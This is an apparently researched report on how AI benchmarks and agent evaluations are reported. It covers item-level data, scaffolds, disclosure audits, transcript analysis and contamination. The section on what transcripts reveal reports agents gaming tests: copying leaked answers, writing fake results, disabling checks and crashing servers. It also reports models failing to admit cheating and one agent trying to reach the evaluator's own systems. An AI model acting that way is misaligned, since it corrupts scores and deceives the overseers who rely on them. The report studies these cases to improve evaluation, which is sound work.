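This probably happened because some models favoured particular animals. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without deducing anything. Wolves are commonly feared, so a model could have learned to prefer that answer from ordinary text.

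The team needed only the item scores and the correct answers to discover the groups, but the completions could provide a more direct test of the explanation. If a model often wrote "wolf" when the correct answer was "sheep", that would be strong evidence of a preference, whereas the item scores would show only that the model was wrong.

The same technique gave a more favourable result for MMLU-Pro. Its four main groups of items seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recalling facts, more than school subjects, which fits the benchmark's aim of testing reasoning. Scores on the calculation items also correlated with scores on two external tests of science and mathematics. But the group labels are tentative, because GPT-5 suggested them after reading 100 items from each group and people then revised them.

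### Checking HELM's results by running them again

Published outputs can also reveal faults in how an evaluation ran. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 of HELM's benchmarks with three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the new item scores with HELM's published ones.

To make sure they were comparing the same items, they gave each one a code calculated from its exact prompt and correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings refer to the same product.

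HELM's published run and the new one each contained 1,000 Entity-Matching items, numbered in the same way, but no item had the same text in both. HELM's code builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample from it. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order, so the same code and random seed picked different pairs. Matching the scores by item number would have compared answers to different questions, making a paired comparison of two models meaningless. Detecting the mismatch required the prompts, or at least codes calculated from them.

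The largest disagreement on matching items was for Pythia on a test of reasoning in natural language. HELM's published completions were all empty and scored zero. The new completions contained text, and some scored points.

HELM's settings made the software stop at the first line break. More detailed logs showed that Pythia had produced text in the original run, but each answer began with a line break, so the software had deleted everything after it. The original run had apparently used a commercial provider, while the new one used Hugging Face's software. Pythia's new score was still low, but the correction showed that the original zero had not measured the model's reasoning.

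On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs gave the same score on about 92% of comparisons for all three models. This was less worrying because HELM had used a temperature of 1, so the answers were partly random. If a model has a probability *p* of getting an item right in each run, the probability that two runs agree is

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)².

The first term is the probability that both answers are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. With *p* at 4%, the runs agree about 92% of the time. Real items vary in difficulty, so agreement is higher than the formula predicts from the average *p*. The comparison was also slightly uneven because HELM had saved only one answer per item, while the new run saved five. The result is consistent with chance but does not rule out a small difference in the software.

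Some smaller disagreements, mostly involving Pythia, remained unexplained. The outputs showed that the answers had changed, but the records did not contain enough about the original software to show why. Raw outputs alone may not explain the problems they reveal. The public record showed the empty completions, for example, but the explanation came from older logs and HELM's source code.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

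Comparing many models' answers to the same items can show whether they fail independently. If two models make the same mistakes, using one to check the other adds little protection.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

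| Data | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 33% | 60% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The first column differs because the leaderboard's questions usually had ten options and HELM's had four. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities.

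Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out because they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were roughly 3,100 such questions, about 22% of the test, and the two models' answers differed on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were directly related, and similar scores alone would not have been a reason to suspect it.

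This study needed only the letter that each model chose, not the full text. Item scores would not have been enough, because they show that two models were both wrong but not whether one chose B and the other C.

Random guessing is a low baseline for judging how often models choose the same wrong answer. Good test writers include tempting wrong options, so models with nothing else in common may still choose the same one. A wrong answer key also makes models appear to share a mistake, because capable models will choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

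*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main reason models make the same errors. The study asked small models to estimate quantities, and they tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Across 105 pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limited the influence of extreme items. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors very little. The analysis required the models' numerical answers, because marking each answer right or wrong would not show whether an estimate was too high or too low.

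*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It used the item-level files of 130 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared each model with models of similar ability from other developers, so shared training within one company cannot explain the trend.

Shared mistakes also affect scoring. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, scoring the others against its answers instead of the answer key. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. Stronger models scored too low because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself. The inflation was greatest for some models from the judge's own company. Evaluators who use a language model to score open-ended answers therefore need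 to check some of its verdicts against reliable answers, and outsiders can repeat that check only if the completions are available.

### Shorter tests that predict the full score

If many items give nearly the same information, an evaluator can leave most of them out. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used published item scores from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard to choose 100 items that could stand in for a full benchmark.

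Their best methods use a richer version of item response theory, in which each item may require several abilities to different degrees. They first estimate each item's properties from the scores of models already evaluated on the full test, then group similar items and choose one from each group. If a chosen item represents 300 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, its result counts for 300 questions.

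The statistical model can also fill in the items that a new model has not answered:

estimated score = (points on the tested items + predicted points on the untested items) / total number of items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a new model answers 70 of the 100 selected items correctly. The statistical model uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to predict that the new model would get 620 of the other 900 right. The estimated score is (70 + 620) / 1,000, or 69%.

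Scores estimated from 100 selected MMLU questions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points for models that were recent at the time. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the estimate would typically be off by about four points for a model scoring around 60%. Using fewer questions can save considerable compute and money, since running a single model on all of HELM could take more than 4,000 GPU hours or cost over $10,000.

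Item scores were enough to build these short tests. According to *100 instances is all you need* (2024), the metabench project also used item scores, selecting items from six datasets by how much information they provided about a model's ability. *100 instances is all you need* tries to predict which individual questions a new model will answer correctly, which an average score cannot show. Estimating whole benchmark scores does not always require item scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing scores from other aggregate scores alone.

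The savings shrink when the new model is unlike the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Choosing items at random and using earlier models' scores to predict the rest beat most of the methods, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the earlier models' data rather than from careful item selection. All the methods became much less accurate for models stronger than the ones they had learned from, as a new leading model would be, and few then did better than averaging the scores on a random sample.

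The text of a model's answers can improve predictions of its score when it has answered very few questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that converts questions and answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning. The method compares how two models respond to similar questions, even if they have never answered the same one, and predicts a model's score from the scores of models that respond in similar ways.

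The table shows the average prediction error for two collections of tests. An error of 0.10 corresponds to 10 percentage points.

| Method | HELM, 1 question per test | HELM, 8 questions per test | Every Eval Ever, 1 question per test | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the answered questions | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Item response theory | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
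| Response text | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Response text combined with other methods | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Using the response text cut the error by more than half compared with averaging when there was one question per test. With eight questions on HELM, the simple average was already more accurate than the text alone, and combining methods was better still. The text is therefore most useful when models have few tests in common. In the part of the Every Eval Ever repository that the researchers examined, 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

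A short test saves money partly by producing less item-level data. With 100 questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects, an evaluator has fewer than two per subject on average. The total may be accurate to within two points, but the run can't show that a model is weak in anatomy. Publishing only short runs brings back the problem that Burnell and colleagues described, even if every answer is public.

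### Chance findings and older models

Dividing the data into many groups creates the same risk of false differences as comparing many pairs of models. If two models are equally good in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, testing each subject separately at the usual 5% threshold will produce about three false differences on average. Small groups make this worse because large gaps can appear in them by chance.

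Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which features to examine, include many varied items and correct for the number of comparisons. Public data make the advance decision hard to enforce, because anyone can divide the items in hundreds of ways and publish the most striking result. Public data also make it easy for others to check that result on different models or items.

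Searches for faulty items carry the same risk. In the MMLU-Pro data from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, discrimination had an average standard error of about 0.07, so an item with a value of −0.05 may be a good item with a weak positive relationship to the rest of the test. Even in the benchmark where Truong and colleagues had the most success, eight of the 50 suspicious items had no clear fault. Automatically deleting every suspicious item would remove good questions, including some that require an ability the rest of the test does not measure.

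School exams usually have thousands of test takers, while many benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models. Those models are also less independent than students, because developers train them on similar data and often build one model from another. Truong and colleagues found that a larger share of flagged items had real faults when they used more models, models from more companies, and newer and larger models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new ones every three months.

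Public collections are sometimes out of date. *Scales++* (October 2025) tested a new way of shortening benchmarks. Its method does not need earlier models' results, but the paper used the published scores of 395 models to train the competing methods and to measure every method's errors. Those scores came from the original Open LLM Leaderboard, although Hugging Face had launched a second version with harder tests in 2024. OpenEval's MMLU analysis likewise covers only models from before November 2023, and the three models in the HELM rerun are small and of a similar age.

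Older data are still good evidence of a misprinted option or a scoring program that rejects "$7.00", because those faults do not depend on the model. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination can go out of date because they depend on which models were tested. Every leading model may now correctly answer the items that separated the models of 2023, and a short test built around those items would give all of them nearly the same score.

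## What must be reported when the model is an agent?

For a multiple-choice question, the raw output is one prompt and one completion. An agent leaves a much longer record because it works through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software that lets a model work this way is called a scaffold. In SWE-bench, for example, the agent gets a software project with a reported bug, and a program tests the code after the agent finishes.

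The scaffold first sends the model the task, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request in the environment, which is the computer system or set of websites where the agent works. It adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

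Only the opening prompt can be the same for every model, because each later prompt also contains the model's earlier actions and what the environment returned. Two evaluators can get different results from the same model on the same task because one scaffold offers better tools, a website has changed or one evaluator stops the run earlier. To see what happened, a reader needs the transcript, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and their results.

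### One run, step by step

In this invented example, an agent must fix a function that miscounts the days between two dates in leap years. The scaffold allows the agent six steps, and hidden tests determine the score.

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 40 file names |
| 2 | Runs the project's own tests | Error: a required package is missing |
| 3 | Downloads the package from the internet | Package installed |
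| 4 | Runs the tests again | 11 pass, and the leap-year test fails |
| 5 | Looks up a newer version of the project online | Finds the corrected function |
| 6 | Copies the function into the project and submits | Hidden tests pass, score 1 |

The same run would have scored 0 with a limit of five steps. Without internet access, the agent could not have installed the package or looked up the correction, though it might have repaired the function unaided. A reader with only the opening prompt and the final code would see a correct repair, but the transcript shows that the agent copied it. The rules of the task determine whether copying counts as a solution.

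### The fields a reader needs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

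They propose a template for reporting agent runs. The table below draws on it and adds network access, spending limits and safeguards.

| Field | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, version of the scoring code | Evaluators sometimes run only part of an expensive benchmark |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings, date, whether safeguards were on | A provider can put a new model behind an old name |
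| Scaffold | Name, version and full instructions | The same model can score differently with another scaffold |
| Tools | Every tool the agent could use | An agent without a browser cannot look anything up |
| Environment | An exact identifier for the software, and any known faults | A missing package can make a task impossible |
| Network access | None, selected sites or the open internet | The answers may be online |
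| Limits | Maximum steps, tokens, time and money | A low limit stops runs that would have succeeded |
| Attempts | Number per task and how the evaluator combined them | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Resources used | Tokens, tool calls, time and cost, with the prices applied | Equal scores can differ greatly in cost |
| Failures | Counts by cause, including interrupted runs | Some failures are not the model's fault |

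Evaluators often package an environment as a container image, a file that holds the programs the agent needs. A label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. A digest is a code calculated from the image's contents, so it identifies exactly one version.

The number of attempts can change a score more than the choice of model does. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

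P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Two reports could therefore give 30% and 83% for the same agent and both be correct.

Limits on computing power have a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising these limits changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

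Network access and safeguards depend on the purpose of the test. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The results therefore do not apply to the models as the public can use them.

### How much the scaffold matters

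*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAL, which standardises agent tests much as HELM standardised tests of language models. HAL covers nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of its chosen models with the same scaffold on only two of these benchmarks.

HAL's software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark, so an evaluator can change one without rewriting the other. It runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. It also records the tokens and cost of every model call. The team used it for 21,730 runs with nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000.

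The team compared specialised scaffolds, each built for one benchmark, with a general scaffold that works on several. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

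The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold may therefore accidentally favour one company's models, as can happen when every model gets the same prompt.

On this benchmark, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison does not show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold.

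Batzner and colleagues compared scaffolds running the same model. On CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and, on average, faster. They also used HAL's results to compare two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but switching to it raised accuracy substantially for one model and lowered it for the other, so, as with chat templates, no fixed correction for the scaffold would work for every model.

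More computation did not reliably improve accuracy either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The team ran most configurations only once because of the cost, so chance may explain some of these differences. For a score near 50% on 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Winning 11 of 12 comparisons is more convincing than any single gap, although all 12 used the same 50 tasks.

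Cost figures also need care. A model offers a good trade-off if no other model, or mixture of models, achieves higher accuracy for the same cost. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on one of eight benchmarks when the HAL team measured cost in dollars, and on three when it counted tokens. Dollar figures also go out of date when prices change. For example, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Readers who have the token counts can recalculate the cost. HAL's cost figures for one coding scaffold were too high because they ignored the discount for text the provider had already processed.

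### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

To find out how much of this information researchers publish, Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined 12 well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks were for agents, and four were static, with a single answer to each item. They scored each paper together with its public code repository, giving 1 for full disclosure in a field, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The overall score is the average across the fields.

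| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and scoring code | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its environment with a digest. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. AgentBench scored the highest of the eight, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type, such as invalid actions and runs that reached the step limit. The audit found omissions but no false statements.

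The extra scaffold field slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. The gap between the agent and static averages comes from the other fields, especially cost, which was scored somewhat unevenly. The static benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got none even though it reported the computing power it used for training. Treating MBPP the same way would lower the static average to 0.59, still well above the agent average.

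One auditor scored every paper once, and some decisions were close. For example, AgentBench got full marks for model settings although it did not give the test date or the software that ran the open models. Half marks would lower the agent average by only about 0.01. The auditor also scored two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, from their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the papers failed to load.

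The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because twelve famous papers are not a representative sample and all of them introduced a benchmark. Developers who later report a new model's score on SWE-bench may disclose either more or less about their scaffold than these papers did. The audit shows that influential papers left these details out, but it does not show how common the omission is today.

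### What transcripts have revealed

Transcripts show what the agent did, which even a complete list of conditions would not. They have revealed successes that did not reflect the ability being tested and failures that the agent did not cause.

#### Agents that found the answer

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which an agent located the correct answer in the benchmark's published dataset or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a scientific programming test, some agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests instead of calculating them.

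The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own past transcripts for similar behaviour. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes SWE-bench Verified runs much like the invented one above, in which agents looked up or installed newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. Other agents disabled checks in the code to make the tests pass.

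| CAISI's benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Using newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks | At least 0.2% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searching online for solutions | At least 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

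On SWE-bench Verified, the two shortcuts together account for about 0.3 percentage points, or one or two of the 500 tasks, which would rarely change a ranking. The 4.8 points on CVE-Bench are more than the gap between many leading models.

Cheating attempts are more common than successes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often. These figures include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's.

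#### Broken environments

Many agents ran into obstacles unrelated to the skill under test, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The table compares how often Kapoor and colleagues found these obstacles and tool-use errors in failed and successful runs. For SciCode, success means solving at least one part of a task.

| Benchmark | Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
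| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |
| AssistantBench | Tool error | 32% | 25% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| CORE-Bench | Tool error | 90% | 84% |
| SciCode | Obstacle in the environment | 44% | 28% |
| SciCode | Tool error | 98% | 100% |

Tool errors were just as common in successful SciCode runs as in failed ones, so reading only the failed transcripts could make them look like the cause of failure. Obstacles in the environment are a more plausible cause, because they were more common in failed runs on all three benchmarks. The difference was huge on AssistantBench, partly because the team counted an obstacle there only if the run ended without a final answer. The transcripts also can't show whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle. Testing that would require removing the obstacle and continuing the run from the same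 point.

AISI found a more dramatic case, in which a configuration error had made one cybersecurity task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This attempt set off a security alert. In a table of scores, the run would have looked like any other failure.

#### Faults in the scaffold

TAU-bench Airline tests whether an agent can handle customer service for an airline. Its official code includes a scaffold that shows the model solved examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues learned from the transcripts that the examples included test items, so they discarded the results.

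A scaffold can also make a model look worse than it is. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions told them to return an answer anyway and mark the run as unsuccessful. Some models followed both instructions by explaining why they had no answer, and the scoring program treated the explanation as a wrong answer. In other cases, a provider temporarily refused requests because it had received too many. If the scaffold did not retry or report the error, the task counted as a failure of the model.

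Transcripts also show the difference between failures that get the same score. A web agent that gives up and one that publishes a user's credit card details both score zero. In HAL's flight-booking tests, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card.

### How models read transcripts

No one can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so evaluators use language models to search them. Kapoor and colleagues used the tool Docent to analyse 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, after excluding TAU-bench. They began with a simple question, such as whether the agent had checked its answer against an independent source. They refined it by trying it on some transcripts, usually turning it into a series of precise yes-or-no decisions. GPT-5 then applied the final version to every run, and people checked a sample of the runs it had flagged.

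This kind of search can go wrong in two ways, which have separate measures:

precision = correctly flagged runs / all flagged runs

recall = correctly flagged runs / all runs with the behaviour

Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs involve cheating, and the model flags 60 runs, 54 of them correctly. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is 54%. A report based on the flags would put the cheating rate at 3% instead of 5%.

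The HAL team measured precision, which was 87% for 49 flagged runs on AssistantBench, 94% for 36 on TAU-bench and 100% for 31 on CORE-Bench. These checks covered whether agents ignored instructions and whether they checked their own results, but did not cover cheating. The team did not measure recall, because that would require reading long transcripts that the model did not flag. On one question, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with GPT-5, with a score of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a person, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

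To estimate how much cheating its model missed, AISI tested it on cases that people had already found. This estimate may be too low if those cases were easier to detect than the rest. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as minimums, and its staff still review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A transcript can therefore include every action without showing why the agent took it.

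Outsiders can run their own searches only if they have the transcripts. HAL published all its transcripts, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, but not every evaluator is willing to publish theirs.

### A cyber test and its stated conditions

A December 2026 result illustrates how much test conditions can affect what a score means. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that agents try to break into. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

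The word "completed" matters here because the two models completed different numbers of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92%, even though the model did not cause the fault.

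AISI also stated several conditions that affect how to read the result.

| Condition | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | The public versions may refuse to do the same thing |
| The network had stronger security controls than an earlier AISI range | Success means more than it did on the small, weakly defended network that a model first broke into earlier in 2026 |
| The models had no human help | The result reflects the models' own ability, not an expert's guidance |
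| AISI had not deliberately planted a way in | The agents had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about |
| All runs used the same network | The result shows how reliably the models break into this network, not how many companies they could attack |

The disabled safeguards make the result less alarming than the score alone, but the stronger controls and the lack of a planted route make it more alarming. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had gone through a security review. News headlines can omit such conditions. Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, does not mention the safeguards, although the article's summary says they were off.

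AISI switched off the safeguards for all three models, so they cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the newer models succeeded. To judge the danger, readers would also need to know whether the newer models could break in with their safeguards on, which would require new runs.

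## What speaks against publishing everything?

A full transcript of AISI's cyber test would let outsiders check the result, but they could also learn from it how to break into real networks. Other published outputs could spoil a test for later models, help a rival company or expose personal data. Each objection applies to only part of the record, so an evaluator can often withhold that part and publish the rest.

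### Contamination

Developers train language models on text from the web, so publishing a benchmark's questions and answers makes contamination more likely. Jacovi, Caciularu, Goldman and Goldberg warn benchmark makers about this risk in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023).

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and unreliable grading as reasons why OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark.

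To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official correction and the tests, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. A separate model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

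All three models could reproduce the official correction or the exact problem wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to recite details of both, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

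This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI presented selected examples and did not estimate how much the models' scores rose as a result.

Keeping model outputs secret would not have prevented the contamination either. The benchmark's tasks came from public software projects, so the bug reports and fixes were online before the benchmark existed. Contamination is therefore a much better reason to withhold new questions and answers than to withhold results on questions that are already public. Releasing those results still carries some risk because it puts more copies of the questions online, along with worked answers.

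Agents with web access can also find answers during the test, as some did on AssistantBench. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after better detection software flagged more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way.

| Set-up | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
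|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| One agent | 3 | Counted all 3 as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |

Each correction removed three correct answers, too few to matter in most comparisons. The reruns also suggest that the model often did not need the leak, so counting every flagged answer as wrong may be too harsh. But the software can only correct for the leaks it detects.

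### Does openness make contamination worse?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers cannot filter a benchmark's items out of their training data if they do not know what those items are. Outsiders who suspect that a model has seen a test can also examine its published responses, although the OpenEval team regards signs of contamination in them as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

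This reply works well for accidental contamination, because a developer that wants clean training data can search it for the published items. Those items would also help a developer that wants to cheat, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data to check whether the developer removed the items or trained on them.

OpenAI's next choice of benchmark better supports the case for openness. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and software engineers in a separate review judged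 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

A test with little contamination can still be a poor test, and model outputs help people discover when this is the case. OpenAI could examine its own models' attempts, but outsiders would have needed published ones.

### Ways to protect a test

Evaluators have several ways to reduce contamination without keeping everything secret.

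| Remedy | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | The evaluator publishes some items and keeps the rest secret | Outsiders cannot check the secret items for faults, and a commercial provider receives them whenever someone tests its model |
| Embargo | The evaluator publishes the items after a fixed period, such as one round of testing | Nobody can check the results while the models are new, and the next round needs new items |
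| Gated access | Researchers register, accept terms of use and sometimes prove who they are | Someone has to vet the applicants, and a single leak can make the items public |
| Encryption | The evaluator uploads the files in scrambled form, so that software collecting web pages cannot read them without the password | Anyone with the password can repost the text, and an agent that can run code may be able to use a password it finds online |
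| Marker strings | Every file contains the same unique string of characters, and developers remove documents containing it from their training data | Developers have to cooperate, and copies without the string get through |

Marker strings, also called canary strings, would not have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, because the original software projects did not contain them. Encrypting the benchmark would not have done so either, because those projects would have stayed unencrypted. OpenAI recommends both measures but also wants more privately written tests. Its GDPval uses tasks written by experts in each field and graded by trained reviewers, which takes far more work than collecting tasks from the web.

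Held-out items can also help to detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the public items should do worse on the secret ones. Suppose a model scores 80% on 800 public items and 74% on 200 secret ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20/800 + 0.74 × 0.26/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the six-point gap runs from about −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The secret items may also be harder. To check this, an evaluator can test an older model trained before the public items were released. If that model also does five or six points worse on the secret items, the gap probably comes from their difficulty.

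Evaluators who keep test items secret can still release each model's score on every item under a coded identifier. Readers can then make paired comparisons between models and flag suspicious items for someone with access to the text to check.

The OpenEval team recommends embargoes, held-out items and verified access, but acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these remedies work in practice or whether communities can sustain them.

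### Dangerous content

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If the model does well, its answers may amount to usable instructions. Publishing them would create an information hazard, meaning that the information itself could help someone do harm. A report can also create an attention hazard by alerting people to a kind of misuse they had not considered.

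McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for these tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. Reports receive one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting it partially and none for missing it. It does not require evaluators to release all the questions and answers. It asks for enough detail to judge how the test worked:

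| Part of the evaluation | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat | The kind of attacker and misuse in question, and which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Example | At least one question with a sample answer, and whether it is typical of the test |
| Test design | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and how the evaluator graded the answers |
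| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompting method, tools and limits on computing power |
| Results | A suitable average or maximum, its uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts performed, or another reference point |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

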